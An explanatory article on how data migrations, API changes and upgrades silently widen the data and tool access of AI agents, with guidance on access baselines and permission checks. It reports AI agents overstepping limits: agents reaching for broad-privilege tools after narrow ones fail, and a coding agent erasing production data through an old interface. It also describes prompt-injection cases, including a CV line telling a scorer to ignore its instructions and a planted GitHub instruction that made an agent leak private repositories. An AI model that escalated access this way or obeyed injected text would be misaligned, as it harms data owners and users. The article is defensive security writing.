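# How system migrations, API changes and platform upgrades open new data access for AI agents

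## What an agent can reach, and how it changes when the agent does not

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, usually under its own account or that of the person it works for. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code and assemble reports from several systems. Other people run the databases, file stores and online services that hold the data for these jobs. When they move data to a new platform, release a new version of an API (the interface through which one program requests something from another) or install an upgrade, an agent can end up with access that nobody approved, even though its model, instructions and settings have not changed.

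### How an agent gets at data

A language model by itself only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The software gives the model a list of tools with a description of each, and the model outputs a structured request for one of them. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. A tool may be a database query, a file operation, a browser or a call to an online service.

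Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, and the agent's software requests the list from the server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits when it announced the current version in July.

The agent must then present a credential (a key, token or account) that the system holding the data accepts as proof of who is calling. The credential usually carries one or more roles, which are named bundles of permissions that an administrator can give to people and agents. Surapani and colleagues stress the difference between authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. An agent can therefore hold a valid token and still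 not be authorized to make the request.

Filters narrow the result further. For example, a row-level policy in a database shows each caller only some rows of a table, and a tool may remove a column of phone numbers before the model sees the answer. Finally, the request needs a network route through firewalls and private networks. Without one, the agent can't reach the data, whatever its credential permits.

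These parts rarely have one owner. A database administrator manages the roles, an outside vendor runs the API, and a network team maintains the firewall. The person responsible for the agent may control little beyond its instructions and its list of tools.

### Effective access and approved access

An agent's effective access is every action it could now take on any piece of data, by any route. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls almost the same idea "effective authority". It treats this as a set of pairs of an operation and a resource, such as reading a particular table, and includes everything the agent can cause to happen, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. Indirect effects matter because an ordinary permission check may miss them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example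 of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve somebody else's request to read it.

The set can be written as a formula. Number the open routes 1 to n. For each route, let P be the set of actions that the credential permits there, and F the set of actions that the filters on that route block. Effective access E is then

E = (P₁ − F₁) ∪ (P₂ − F₂) ∪ … ∪ (Pₙ − Fₙ)

An agent can reach a record if, on at least one open route, the credential permits access and no filter blocks it. A filter therefore protects a record only if every other open route also keeps the agent away from that record.

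Approved access, A, is what the responsible people agreed the agent may do. The problem is any access in E but not in A.

A dental practice might use an agent to answer patients' questions about appointments. Its only tool is a lookup function that came with the booking software. It runs under an account with the role "front desk", which can read everything in the practice's shared folder. The folder holds an appointment book and a price list. The lookup function removes the "reason for visit" column before returning results, so the agent can read prices and appointment times but no medical details. This is exactly the access the dentists approved.

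Four kinds of change can widen this access, and in none of them does anyone touch the agent.

| How access widens | What moves in the formula | At the dental practice |
|---|---|---|
| A grant gains power | P grows, because the same permission now covers more actions | An update lets the "front desk" role edit appointments as well as read them, so the agent can cancel a patient's visit |
| New data falls under an old grant | P grows, because the same permission now covers more data | The manager saves the payroll file in the shared folder, and the agent can read it |
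| A restriction is lost | F shrinks | The new booking software calls the column "notes"; the filter still looks for "reason for visit" and removes nothing |
| A second route opens | Another term joins the union | The software adds a search tool with its own copy of the appointment book, and the filter on the lookup function does not cover it |

A list of an agent's permissions can mislead because administrators seldom grant access item by item. They write a rule, such as "everything in this folder", that also covers whatever is added later. If someone adds a payroll file to the folder, the agent gains access to it even though the wording of the permission hasn't changed.

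A grant can gain power without any action by the person who issued it. In 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could call Google's Gemini AI service with Google API keys that website owners had published for services such as maps. A second route can be an old one. In the PocketOS deletion, a coding agent in real use erased a company's production data through an older interface that the company's hosting provider had left open. One upgrade can also bring several of these changes, and the new booking software in the example could easily bring all of them except the one involving the payroll file.

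Changes can also narrow an agent's access, but people tend to notice this quickly because the agent stops doing its job and somebody complains. Extra access is easier to miss because it produces no error message.

### Why this matters more for an agent than for a script

Companies have run automated scripts under broad credentials for decades, and the formula applies to them too. But a fixed script makes only the calls a programmer wrote into it. If its account gains the right to read the payroll file, the script still fetches only appointment times, and the new right goes unused unless somebody steals the credential or breaks into the script.

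An agent chooses which tools to call as it works. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them on its own, based on the conversation, though it also recommends that a person be able to refuse any call. An agent may therefore use a new tool as soon as it appears in the list.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents use more privilege than a task needs, testing eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow-privilege tools and three broad-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool when an untried narrow one remained in more than 30% of cases. The most restrained models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, did so in under 10%.

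The models were more likely to turn to the broad tools when the researchers made the narrow ones return temporary faults, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 cases, but turned to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13 cases and after trying two in 35. These were simulations, and newer models may do better. But connection errors are common while a system is being moved, so a migration could give an agent extra access and make it more likely to use that access in the same week.

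Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means placing hostile text in material the agent processes so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. David C doubts that developers can ever fully fix this vulnerability, and advises them to assume that a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker the agent's tools.

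On that view, the harm an attacker can do depends on the agent's effective access. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the security firm Invariant Labs, showed how an attacker could exploit such excess access. An instruction they planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found there. The token also covers any repository the user gains access to later, so the agent can reach new data without a new grant.

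Success rates for prompt injection attacks vary widely by model. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 40 long tasks with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. Later models can be much more resistant. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan.

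Results like these are a good reason to choose a resistant model, but they are weak evidence of whether an agent will stray without an attacker, and a resistant model doesn't reduce effective access. In a July 2026 post on its security blog, Microsoft warns against relying on prompts, or on assurances that "the agent will only do X", in place of hard limits on authorization. A new connection also adds more than access to its own contents. Microsoft notes in the same post that an agent connected to a mailbox, a file store, a ticket queue and a code repository can combine them in ways that no one approved as a whole, even though each connection may look harmless by itself.

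### A review is true of one day

In an access review, responsible people check that effective access matches approved access at one moment. Approved access then stays the same until someone amends it, while effective access changes whenever anybody edits a role, saves a file, renames a column or opens a port. The dentists' approval was sound when they gave it, and an auditor who reads the record a year later will find nothing wrong with it.

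Parkinson and colleagues observe that the identities, roles and access lists that agents rely on change slowly, and that organisations review them "periodically, if at all". Microsoft recommends regular reviews, and fresh approval whenever an agent's workflow changes materially. The approval rule would catch a pattern Microsoft describes, in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than the new task needs. It would miss everything in the table above, because the dental agent's workflow never changed.

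An approved tool list can also go out of date. Under the MCP specification, the tools a server offers may change over time, and a server that supports change notices should send them to subscribed agent software. Whether the person who approved the original list learns of a change depends on how the company built its agent.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for comments on whether authorization policies can adjust when an agent gains new tools. It also asked how to determine the minimum permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at the start.

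Jason Meller, a vice-president at the password-management company 1Password, told Help Net Security in *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorised an agent's access should answer for what the agent does with it. A migration that widens an agent's access makes this rule hard to apply, because the person who authorised it approved less than the agent now has, and the administrator who widened it may never have heard of the agent.

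### How common the gap is

The best-known figures come from 1Password. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff, conducted from 26 May to 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Agents were reaching unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and 71% of respondents said that agents had access to sensitive material such as customer information or personnel records. One IT executive described an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, which led to inaccurate reporting that took the company a while to trace.

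The survey's most quoted finding is that agents reach about twice as much as their companies have approved. Help Net Security reported this as twice as much data, but the figure does not measure volume. For each type of data, such as personnel records or regulated data, the underlying chart compares what respondents said agents are allowed to access with what they said agents can access in practice, and nobody inspected the systems to check. Atwell concedes that no one can offer "more than a best guess" about what agents are accessing, and a third of the IT and security respondents did not know how many agents or other non-human accounts their company had.

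1Password sells tools for controlling access, and Atwell's article ends by recommending one, so the company benefits from an alarming number. The survey is still useful, but its 41% figure is better read as a sign that the gap is widespread than as a measurement of it. The published results also do not isolate migrations, API changes or upgrades as a cause, so an agent that received too much access on its first day counts the same as one that gained it when somebody moved a database.

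Okta, which sells identity software, found similar uncertainty in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), its survey of more than 300 security chiefs and executives. Fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they had authority to do. A company that cannot answer these questions before a migration has no baseline for checking whether its agents' access changed.

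## Recording an agent's access before a change

An access baseline is a dated record of an agent's effective access, which a reviewer can compare with the agent's access after a change. Someone has to make it before the work begins, because the old roles and filters may be gone once a migration is over, and few administrators could say from memory which rows an agent could read three months earlier.

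NIST, the most likely source of a standard form for such a record, is still collecting comments. Its February draft asked, among many other questions, what metadata an agent's identity needs, and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of AI), has a summary of those comments and invites more, but the project has not yet published a practice guide. In the meantime, a team can base a usable record on Microsoft's advice, NIST's warnings and a guide that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026.

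### The inventory, step by step

1. List every agent and the people who answer for it. Include trial projects and agents that staff run on their own laptops. Microsoft's best-practice guide to Entra Agent ID, its system for managing agent identities, separates the sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose, from the owner, who looks after it technically. A baseline needs both names, because the owner can explain a permission and the sponsor can decide whether the agent should have it. The guide also recommends a separate identity for each agent. If three agents share an account, no log will show which of them read a file.

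2. List the credentials each agent holds, and then those it could find. In August 2026 Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warned, in NIST's *Back to the Future*, that people commonly hand agents their own credentials, and that teams often leave long-lived keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some agents run under a staff member's local account and can do whatever that person can. Even an agent with tight permissions may come across an orphaned credential, one that nobody looks after any more, and use it to gain further access. The search should therefore cover the files, logs and settings that the agent can read. For each credential, write down who issued it, what it opens and when it expires.

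3. Follow groups and roles down to actual permissions. An agent may have access through a group it belongs to, or through a role that contains another role. In Microsoft's cloud alone, Microsoft lists six ways of granting access: Azure roles, Entra roles, OAuth permission grants, application roles, access packages and group memberships. Permissions can also pass down from a "blueprint", the template from which a company creates agents of one kind. Microsoft bars agents from its most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, but the roles it allows them still include Global Reader and SharePoint Administrator, so the bar is no substitute for checking.

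4. List the tools and the endpoints (the addresses to which they send requests). Note each tool's version and the credential it uses, and include older versions of an API that still respond. The six agencies, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. A tool list does not settle what an agent may do, however. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it has authorization to take. An agent that can run its own code may also call any endpoint that accepts its credential, whether or not a tool for it exists.

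5. List the data sources and their derived copies. Name the tables, folders and mailboxes, then look for second copies in search indexes, caches, exports and the agent's own memory. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can outlast the agent's access to the source. Each copy therefore needs its own entry, with the restrictions that apply to the copy.

6. Note the filters and network rules, and what each depends on. The dental practice's filter depended on a column called "reason for visit". Had somebody written that down, whoever renamed the column would have had a chance to notice. Where a filter hides rows, count the rows the agent sees and the rows in the table, since a pair of numbers is easier to check later than a description of a rule. Firewall openings and private network connections belong here too.

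7. Date the result and store it where the agent cannot edit it. Microsoft's guide advises keeping agents' configuration in source control, the system programmers use to track every change to a file. A baseline benefits from the same treatment, because earlier versions remain available and each edit has a name beside it. Few people should be able to read it, as it would also be a useful map for an attacker.

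### Copying settings or working out what they permit

The easy way to carry out these steps is to copy each system's settings, which a script can do every night for every agent. But a list of settings seldom matches what the agent can do, and the difference varies from one product to the next.

The SHOW GRANTS command covers different kinds of privileges in Snowflake, CockroachDB and Databricks. In Snowflake, it lists explicitly granted privileges, according to Snowflake's *SHOW GRANTS*. The listing for a user omits PUBLIC, a role that every user has automatically and that Snowflake gives some access by default. Privileges on tables that do not exist yet appear only under a separate command. In CockroachDB, according to Cockroach Labs' *SHOW GRANTS*, a query about a table returns only the privileges granted on it directly, while a query about a user also returns those the user inherits through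 roles. In Databricks, the command lists granted, inherited and denied privileges together, according to Microsoft's documentation.

The output format of a command that lists access can also change. Snowflake's *SHOW GRANTS output consistency improvement (Pending)* describes a 2026 update after which SHOW GRANTS reports some objects as "VIEW" instead of "TABLE" and drops a prefix from some names. A script comparing output from before and after the update would report differences even if the agent's access had not changed. A stored baseline should therefore include the command, the software version and the date.

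The more laborious way is to work out an agent's effective access by tracing every group, role, default and filter that applies to it, then recording which actions it can still take on each piece of data. A few live test requests made under the agent's own identity can check the result. This takes someone who knows each system's rules and has permission to inspect them. On Databricks, for instance, generally only an administrator, the object's owner or someone with management rights over it can see everyone's privileges on an object.

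Resolving also reveals combinations of connections that are risky together but look harmless one at a time. Microsoft recommends analysing permissions in aggregate to catch them, but Booth and colleagues treated how to judge the sensitivity of combined data as an open question, so a person still has to review the list.

Few companies would have the resources to resolve the access of every agent. A sensible approach is to copy every agent's settings automatically, and to resolve access fully only for agents that handle sensitive data or depend on a system that is about to change.

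### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent that works under its own account has one set of permissions, so one baseline describes its access. Microsoft's authorization guide gives the example of an agent that draws organisation charts and needs to read every employee's profile. Other agents use the permissions of the user they are working for. When such an agent schedules meetings for a user called Alice, it can manage only her calendar.

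A borrowing agent's access therefore differs from person to person. Let U be the set of actions a particular user may take, and S the scopes, meaning the actions that the agent has permission to take for its users. While it works for that user, the agent's access through this route is

U ∩ S

which contains only the actions found in both sets. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a stricter scheme. Each operation carries the user's token, the agent's own identity and details of the task, such as the incident that triggered it, and the agent can do only what all three permit.

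Recording U ∩ S for every employee of a large company is impractical. A workable baseline lists the agent's scopes, the people who may use it, and the resolved access of a few of them, including whoever has the widest rights. The same agent might reach the payroll files in the finance director's session but only a price list in a receptionist's.

Microsoft prefers agents to use rights borrowed from the user where those are enough for the job. Borrowed rights keep one user from reaching another's data through the agent. But they make the baseline less stable, because the agent's access can grow whenever a user's does, as with the coding assistant's GitHub token.

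An agent that borrows a right from a user has limits of its own, and a well-designed log names both the agent and the user. If the agent signs in with Alice's password instead, it has all of Alice's access, and the log shows only Alice.

Many agents mix the two arrangements, and Microsoft observes that teams consistently fail to say clearly which one applies. The baseline should state which applies to each route. For example, an agent might read a document with Alice's rights and save a summary to a memory that it keeps under its own account. If Bob's session can search that memory, Bob can learn what is in a document he cannot open. An agent may also keep working after the user who started it has signed out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a clear policy on whether credentials then expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation, and the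 baseline should state which of these happens.

### Finding what the list leaves out

The first version of the inventory will have gaps, and logs are the easiest way to find them. Microsoft's sign-in logs for agents, for example, include every token an agent obtains, with the resource it was for and the type of credential. A team can compare three months of these entries with the inventory.

A log entry from an unlisted identity points to an agent missing from the list or a forgotten key. If a listed agent has been calling an API that is not in its record, the team has missed an access route. A listed agent with no log entries may be abandoned, or it may run only at the end of the financial year, so somebody should ask before deleting it. Microsoft suggests looking every quarter for agents that have no sponsor, an outdated description or no recent activity.

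Agents that use a person's password are harder to find because the log entries carry that person's name. Unusual timing or volume can be a sign of an agent, for example when an accountant's login opens 900 files at three in the morning.

All of this depends on detailed logs. Microsoft's July post recommends logging the agent's identity, the role it used, its effective scope, the resource, the action, the user it was acting for, the time, and an identifier that links one request across several systems. A log that contains only the model's replies is useless for this purpose.

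Even a complete log covers only what an agent has done. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should also examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible. An agent that has not opened the payroll file for three months may still be able to open it, so logs can correct an inventory of its access but cannot replace one.

The six agencies also recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing any agent or key not in it. Refusing unregistered agents reveals forgotten ones quickly because they stop working, but one of them may be doing necessary work, such as sending invoices. Microsoft's access policies have a report-only mode that lets administrators test a rule before enforcing it, and it makes sense to start there.

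### What a usable record contains

Each entry in the baseline should be specific enough that a stranger could test it. For example, a fictional software company has a support agent that answers customers' questions from a data warehouse. The agent runs under a service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The account's active role, "support", can read 12 tables. One of them holds customer records, and a row-level policy limits the agent to 8,000 of that table's 200,000 rows, which cover the customers it serves. The baseline entry for that table has eight fields.

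| Field | Entry for the customer table |
|---|---|
| Identity | Service account "support-agent", under the role "support" |
| Action | Read |
| Resource | Customer table in the data warehouse |
| Row or column limits | 8,000 of 200,000 rows, under a row-level policy |
| Route | The agent's query tool, over the company's private network |
| Reason | To look up the customer who is asking |
| Owner | Head of support as sponsor; warehouse administrator as technical owner |
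| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |

People tend to leave the reason and the expiry date blank. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions granted ad hoc accumulate, and recommends an approval process that requires a business justification and sets an end date.

The reason for each entry also matters when comparing access before and after a change. A baseline records what the agent can do, including anything it should not be able to do. If the agent had too much access before a migration and has the same access afterwards, the two records will match and the comparison will not reveal the problem. If nobody can give a reason for an entry, the sponsor should decide whether the agent keeps that access before anyone treats the baseline as sound.

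The other 11 tables have similar entries with no row limit. The support agent's baseline is therefore 12 tables, one of them limited.

The service account also holds two inactive roles left over from earlier projects. "Billing" can read 30 other tables. "Reporting" can read 25 tables, including 5 of the 12 that "support" can read and 20 that neither other role can. The agent's query tool always connects under "support" and accepts only read queries, so the agent cannot switch roles by itself. If it could, the 50 additional tables would already be part of its effective access.

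Real products have dormant permissions too. According to Snowflake's *Overview of Access Control*, privileges given directly to a user take effect only when a setting for secondary roles is ALL. An account can therefore hold privileges for years that it cannot use, and a test of what it can reach will not find them.

At the support agent's company, nobody is sure whether a monthly job still needs the two old roles, so the administrator leaves them in place. An upgrade might activate these roles, so the record lists them as held but inactive, separately from the 12 tables, and names every table each role could read.

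## Moving data to a new platform without losing its restrictions

A migration usually has five stages. The team decides how permissions in the old system will translate into the new one, copies the data in bulk, runs both systems for a time, switches people and agents over, and then cleans up. An agent can gain access at any stage. Some of that access lasts only until the cleanup, so comparing access before and after the migration would miss it.

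### Translating permissions

Few systems offer the same set of permissions, so a migration tool has to drop or approximate some of them. Microsoft's SharePoint Migration Tool moves files from a company's own servers into SharePoint, the file-sharing service in Microsoft 365. According to Microsoft's *What happens to the permissions on a migrated file?*, the tool carries over Read, Write and Full control permissions from a file share but does not save special permissions such as Deny.

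Administrators use Deny to make an exception to a broad grant. Suppose all staff can read a "Projects" folder, and a planning agent's account belongs to the all-staff group. An administrator has denied that account the subfolder "Acquisitions". If G is the set of accounts with a grant and D the set with a denial, the accounts that can open the subfolder are

G − D

before the migration and simply G after it. The agent is in both sets, so it can now read the acquisition plans. Everyone who had access before still has it, and nobody complains.

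To catch lost restrictions, the team can export every Deny entry from the file share before the move. It then has to reproduce those restrictions in SharePoint using only grants, usually by giving each affected folder its own list of permitted people, and then check that each denied account is still refused access.

Other migration products have similar limits. ShareGate, which sells a competing tool, supports only five standard access levels and no special ones. When a company moves a Windows file share to Google Drive, users still can't open folders they were denied access to, but according to CloudM's *Permission Migration Watchpoints*, folders that the old server hid from a user have appeared greyed out since February 2026. An agent listing the drive on that user's behalf may therefore see the folder names, and a name like "Redundancies, spring" reveals sensitive information even if the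 folder stays closed.

Files can also arrive without any of their old permissions. If nobody has matched the old accounts to accounts in Microsoft 365, the migrated files take the default permissions of their destination. If that is a library open to a group such as "Everyone" or "All staff", the whole company can open the files, and so can any agent whose account belongs to that group. The list of unmatched accounts should be empty before the copy starts, and the first batch should go into a library that only the migration team can open.

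Inherited permissions cause a less obvious problem. A SharePoint file normally takes its permissions from the folder, library and site above it, unless someone has "broken" inheritance by giving the file its own. When the source is an older SharePoint server, the tool migrates a file's own permissions but not its inherited ones. A salary spreadsheet protected only by its old library's permissions therefore takes on those of the new library, which may be looser.

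A migration can also expose files that were already at the destination. If the migration tool is set to preserve permissions, copying a file share into the top level of an existing library changes the library's own permissions. Depending on the library, the source folder's permissions either replace the existing ones or are added to them. Files already in the library that inherit its permissions then take on the new ones. For example, if a purchasing agent can read the "Suppliers" share and the team copies that share into the top level of the legal department's library, the agent may also be able to read the department's contracts. Copying the share into a subfolder doesn't change the permissions of the library or its existing files. The before-and-after comparison should therefore include the destination's existing files.

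Microsoft lists separate settings for preserving file-share permissions, SharePoint permissions and inheritance. The migration record should include how the team set each one, because two runs with different settings can leave the same files with different access.

### Groups with the same name

Atlassian makes Jira, for tracking tasks, and Confluence, for shared documents. Many customers are moving from Data Center, which they run on their own servers, to Atlassian's cloud. The company's migration assistants match groups by name. If the cloud site already has a group called "Marketing", the assistant adds the migrated users to it and leaves the group's permissions as they are. Atlassian's *Understand problems with duplicate or re-migrated groups* describes a case where the server's Marketing group can only view Confluence pages but the cloud's can also edit them, so the migrated members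 gain the right to edit.

Atlassian's *How Confluence users and groups are migrated* warns that matching groups by name "could result in permission escalation". If an agent's account is in a server group with the same name as a cloud group, the agent could gain the cloud group's permissions, so an agent approved only to read pages could start changing them. An agent already in the cloud group could also gain access to newly migrated documents that only the server group could see before.

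The assistant matches individual accounts by email address. If an account is disabled on the server but has access to the cloud product, it keeps that access. An agent's account that a company disabled on the old system may therefore still work on the new one.

Before migrating, the team should compare the two lists of groups, including each group's members and permissions. If a name appears on both lists, the team should rename one group or have somebody approve the combined result. Atlassian lists renaming either group as a workaround, but calls renaming a server group "not straightforward" because it means editing the database. The migration assistant asks for approval of group permissions at the first migration, which is a convenient time to compare them with the baseline. It does not migrate global settings or site-wide permissions, and Atlassian's *How Jira users and groups are migrated*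 describes the same rule for Jira. Somebody has to set these by hand, using the baseline to see what they were.

### Copying tables without their policies

In a database, a row-level policy belongs to a table, so a copy of the rows in another table does not automatically have it. This short example in PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, creates a restricted table and then copies it:

```sql
-- The original: "support" sees only its own customers
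ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY support_rows ON customers
    FOR SELECT TO support USING (desk = 'support');
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO support;

-- The copy, made by the table's owner, who sees every row
CREATE TABLE customers_new (LIKE customers INCLUDING ALL);
INSERT INTO customers_new SELECT * FROM customers;
GRANT SELECT ON customers_new TO support;
```

The "support" role can now read every row of `customers_new`. `INCLUDING ALL` copies things such as comments, constraints, defaults and indexes, but not policies, for which PostgreSQL's *CREATE TABLE* lists no option. The command does not copy permissions either, so an administrator would add the last line to get the agent working again. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a table has no policies by default, and anyone with permission to read it can read all of it.

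The same mistake can fail safely or dangerously, depending on which step someone forgets. If the administrator turns on row security for the new table but forgets the policy, PostgreSQL shows the agent no rows, and somebody soon notices. If the administrator creates the policy but forgets to turn on row security, PostgreSQL ignores the policy and the agent sees everything. A check has to cover both:

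```sql
SELECT c.relname, c.relrowsecurity, p.policyname
FROM pg_class c
LEFT JOIN pg_policies p ON p.tablename = c.relname
WHERE c.relname IN ('customers', 'customers_new');
```

In this example, the query returns "true" and the policy name for the old table, and "false" and a blank for the new one.

PostgreSQL's developers have argued over whether copying a table should also copy its policies. Jian He (2025) proposed an option for this in *CREATE TABLE LIKE INCLUDING POLICIES*, and one reviewer thought policies were very easy to forget. Tom Lane (2026) replied that he doubted the feature was a good idea. Policies are closely tied to a table's owner and permissions, which the command does not copy, and `INCLUDING ALL` would start copying policies too, which Lane thought would seldom be right. The proposal was still waiting for review in mid-2026, so for now whoever copies a table has to recreate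 its policies.

PostgreSQL's dump and restore programs, which teams often use to move whole databases, can carry row security policies across. But a `--no-policies` option, announced in *pg_dump, pg_dumpall, pg_restore* (Lane, 2025), leaves out both the policies and the commands that turn row security on. Searching the migration scripts for that option is a useful check when reviewing a migration.

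Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, calls its row-level policies "row access policies". Snowflake's *Understanding row access policies* describes how three ways of creating a table from another one treat them:

| Command | Rows in the new table | Policy on the new table |
|---|---|---|
| `CREATE TABLE … AS SELECT` | The rows that the policy lets the copying role see | None |
| `CREATE TABLE … LIKE` | None | None |
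| `CREATE TABLE … CLONE` | All | The original policy, or a clone of it |

With `AS SELECT`, the rows copied depend on which role runs the command. A role that can read only some rows makes an incomplete copy, and the natural fix is to repeat the copy with a role that can read them all. The new table then holds every row but has no policy. If the support agent's role has access to that table, the agent could read all 200,000 customer rows instead of the 8,000 it was limited to in the previous section.

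Replacing a table in place is riskier, because the agent's access can survive while the limit on it disappears. Snowflake's *CREATE TABLE* explains that `CREATE OR REPLACE` amounts to dropping the old table and creating a new one with the same name. Adding `COPY GRANTS` keeps the old table's access privileges, but a policy is not a privilege. A job that rebuilds the customer table this way leaves the agent with permission to read it and removes the policy that limited what it saw. The safer method is to name the policy in the command that creates the table:

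```sql
CREATE TABLE customers_new (id NUMBER, name VARCHAR, desk VARCHAR)
    WITH ROW ACCESS POLICY support_rows ON (desk)
    AS SELECT id, name, desk FROM customers;
```

Snowflake's `POLICY_REFERENCES` function lists the policies attached to a table. Comparing its output for the old and new tables would reveal a missing policy.

Cloning a table keeps the policies set on the table itself, but it can lose protection set at a higher level. For example, a team can use a tag to apply a masking policy, which hides column values such as card numbers, to a whole schema (a named group of tables). According to Snowflake's *Cloning considerations*, a table cloned into a different schema loses that protection and gets whatever the destination's tags provide, which may be nothing. Cloning a whole schema also clones its policies, so if an administrator later tightens the original policy, the cloned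 tables keep the older, looser one.

A policy's wording also matters. In August 2026 the consultancy Classmethod tested policies on data shared between two Snowflake accounts. A masking policy that hid values only from one named role exposed the raw values to everyone on the receiving side. Renaming roles during a migration could have a similar effect. If a policy hides phone numbers from "support" and the new platform calls that role "customer_service", an agent in that role sees the numbers. If the policy instead showed the numbers only to "billing", a renamed role might lose access but would not gain it.

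### While both systems are running

Larger migrations tend to move one department or project at a time, so an agent may hold credentials for both systems for months. Removing a permission in one system does not stop the agent from using the other.

Atlassian gives an example with a group called "Admins", which has four members on the server and the same four in the cloud. An administrator removes one of them on the server and migrates the group again. The cloud group still has four members, because the assistant adds new members and never removes old ones. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the server group's members at each migration, and C₀ is whoever was in the cloud group to begin with, then the cloud group ends up as

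C₀ ∪ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

The cloud group contains everyone who belonged to the server group at any of the migrations, unless somebody removes them by hand. A company might migrate "Admins" while a reporting agent is a member, take the agent out of the server group in March, and in April move documents that only "Admins" may read. The agent could still read them in the cloud.

Atlassian advises repeating every membership change by hand on the other platform. After each phase, the team should also list everyone who is in the cloud group but not in the server group, and either explain why each person is there or remove them.

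Atlassian recommends rehearsing a migration on a test site outside the company's main cloud organisation, because sites in the same organisation share users and groups. A trial run inside the main organisation could add accounts to groups that real users and agents already depend on.

### Switching the agent over

On the day of the switch, the agent gets a new connection and often a new account. If its first requests fail, somebody under pressure may well give it a broader role, because that is the quickest fix. The person responsible should compare the new account's permissions with the baseline, entry by entry, before the switch, while there is time to fix a missing permission properly. Any emergency grant needs an end date, and somebody should revoke the old system's credential on the day of the switch.

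A migration can also make the terms of an approval obsolete. New Confluence Cloud sites control access to document spaces only through roles. According to Atlassian's *What to expect from roles when migrating Confluence data*, migrating from Data Center resets such a site to an older system in which administrators choose individual permissions for each user. If an agent's approval names only a role, someone needs to work out which individual permissions that role included and compare them with the agent's current permissions.

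### Staging copies and loader accounts

Teams often load data into a temporary staging copy to clean and convert it before moving it to its final place. This copy may contain every row but none of the original's policies, and the agent might have access to it from the start. In Snowflake, for example, an administrator can give a role "future grants", which apply to every table later created in a schema. If the agent's role has a future grant to read tables in the schema where the team creates its staging table, the agent can read that table as soon as it exists. Similarly, the payroll file in the earlier example takes its access from the shared folder where it is saved.

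Before the copy begins, someone should list the future grants on the schema the team plans to use. It's simpler still to put staging tables in a schema that no agent's role can use.

A rehearsal copy of a whole database needs a separate check. Cloning a Snowflake database copies the permissions on all the schemas and tables inside it, but not those on the database itself. The agent can't access the clone until someone gives its role permission to use the new database, and that grant also makes the copied permissions effective. A reviewer who looked only at the grant would not see which tables it opens to the agent.

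The loader account, which copies the data, needs to read everything in the old system and write to the new one, so it is usually among the most powerful accounts in the project. In PostgreSQL it also owns the tables it creates, and a table's owner normally bypasses its row-level policies. If somebody later connects an agent through the loader account because it already works, those policies won't restrict the agent, even if the team recreated them all correctly. An agent might also find the loader's password in a forgotten configuration file, which is the orphaned-credential problem that NIST describes.

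At the end of the project, the team should list the owner of every new table and transfer ownership to an account that no agent uses. PostgreSQL's `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` setting applies the policies to the owner as well, though superusers and accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute still bypass them. Then the team can disable the loader account and check that logging in with it fails. If the baseline lists each staging copy and loader account with an expiry date, the team can use those entries to clear them up.

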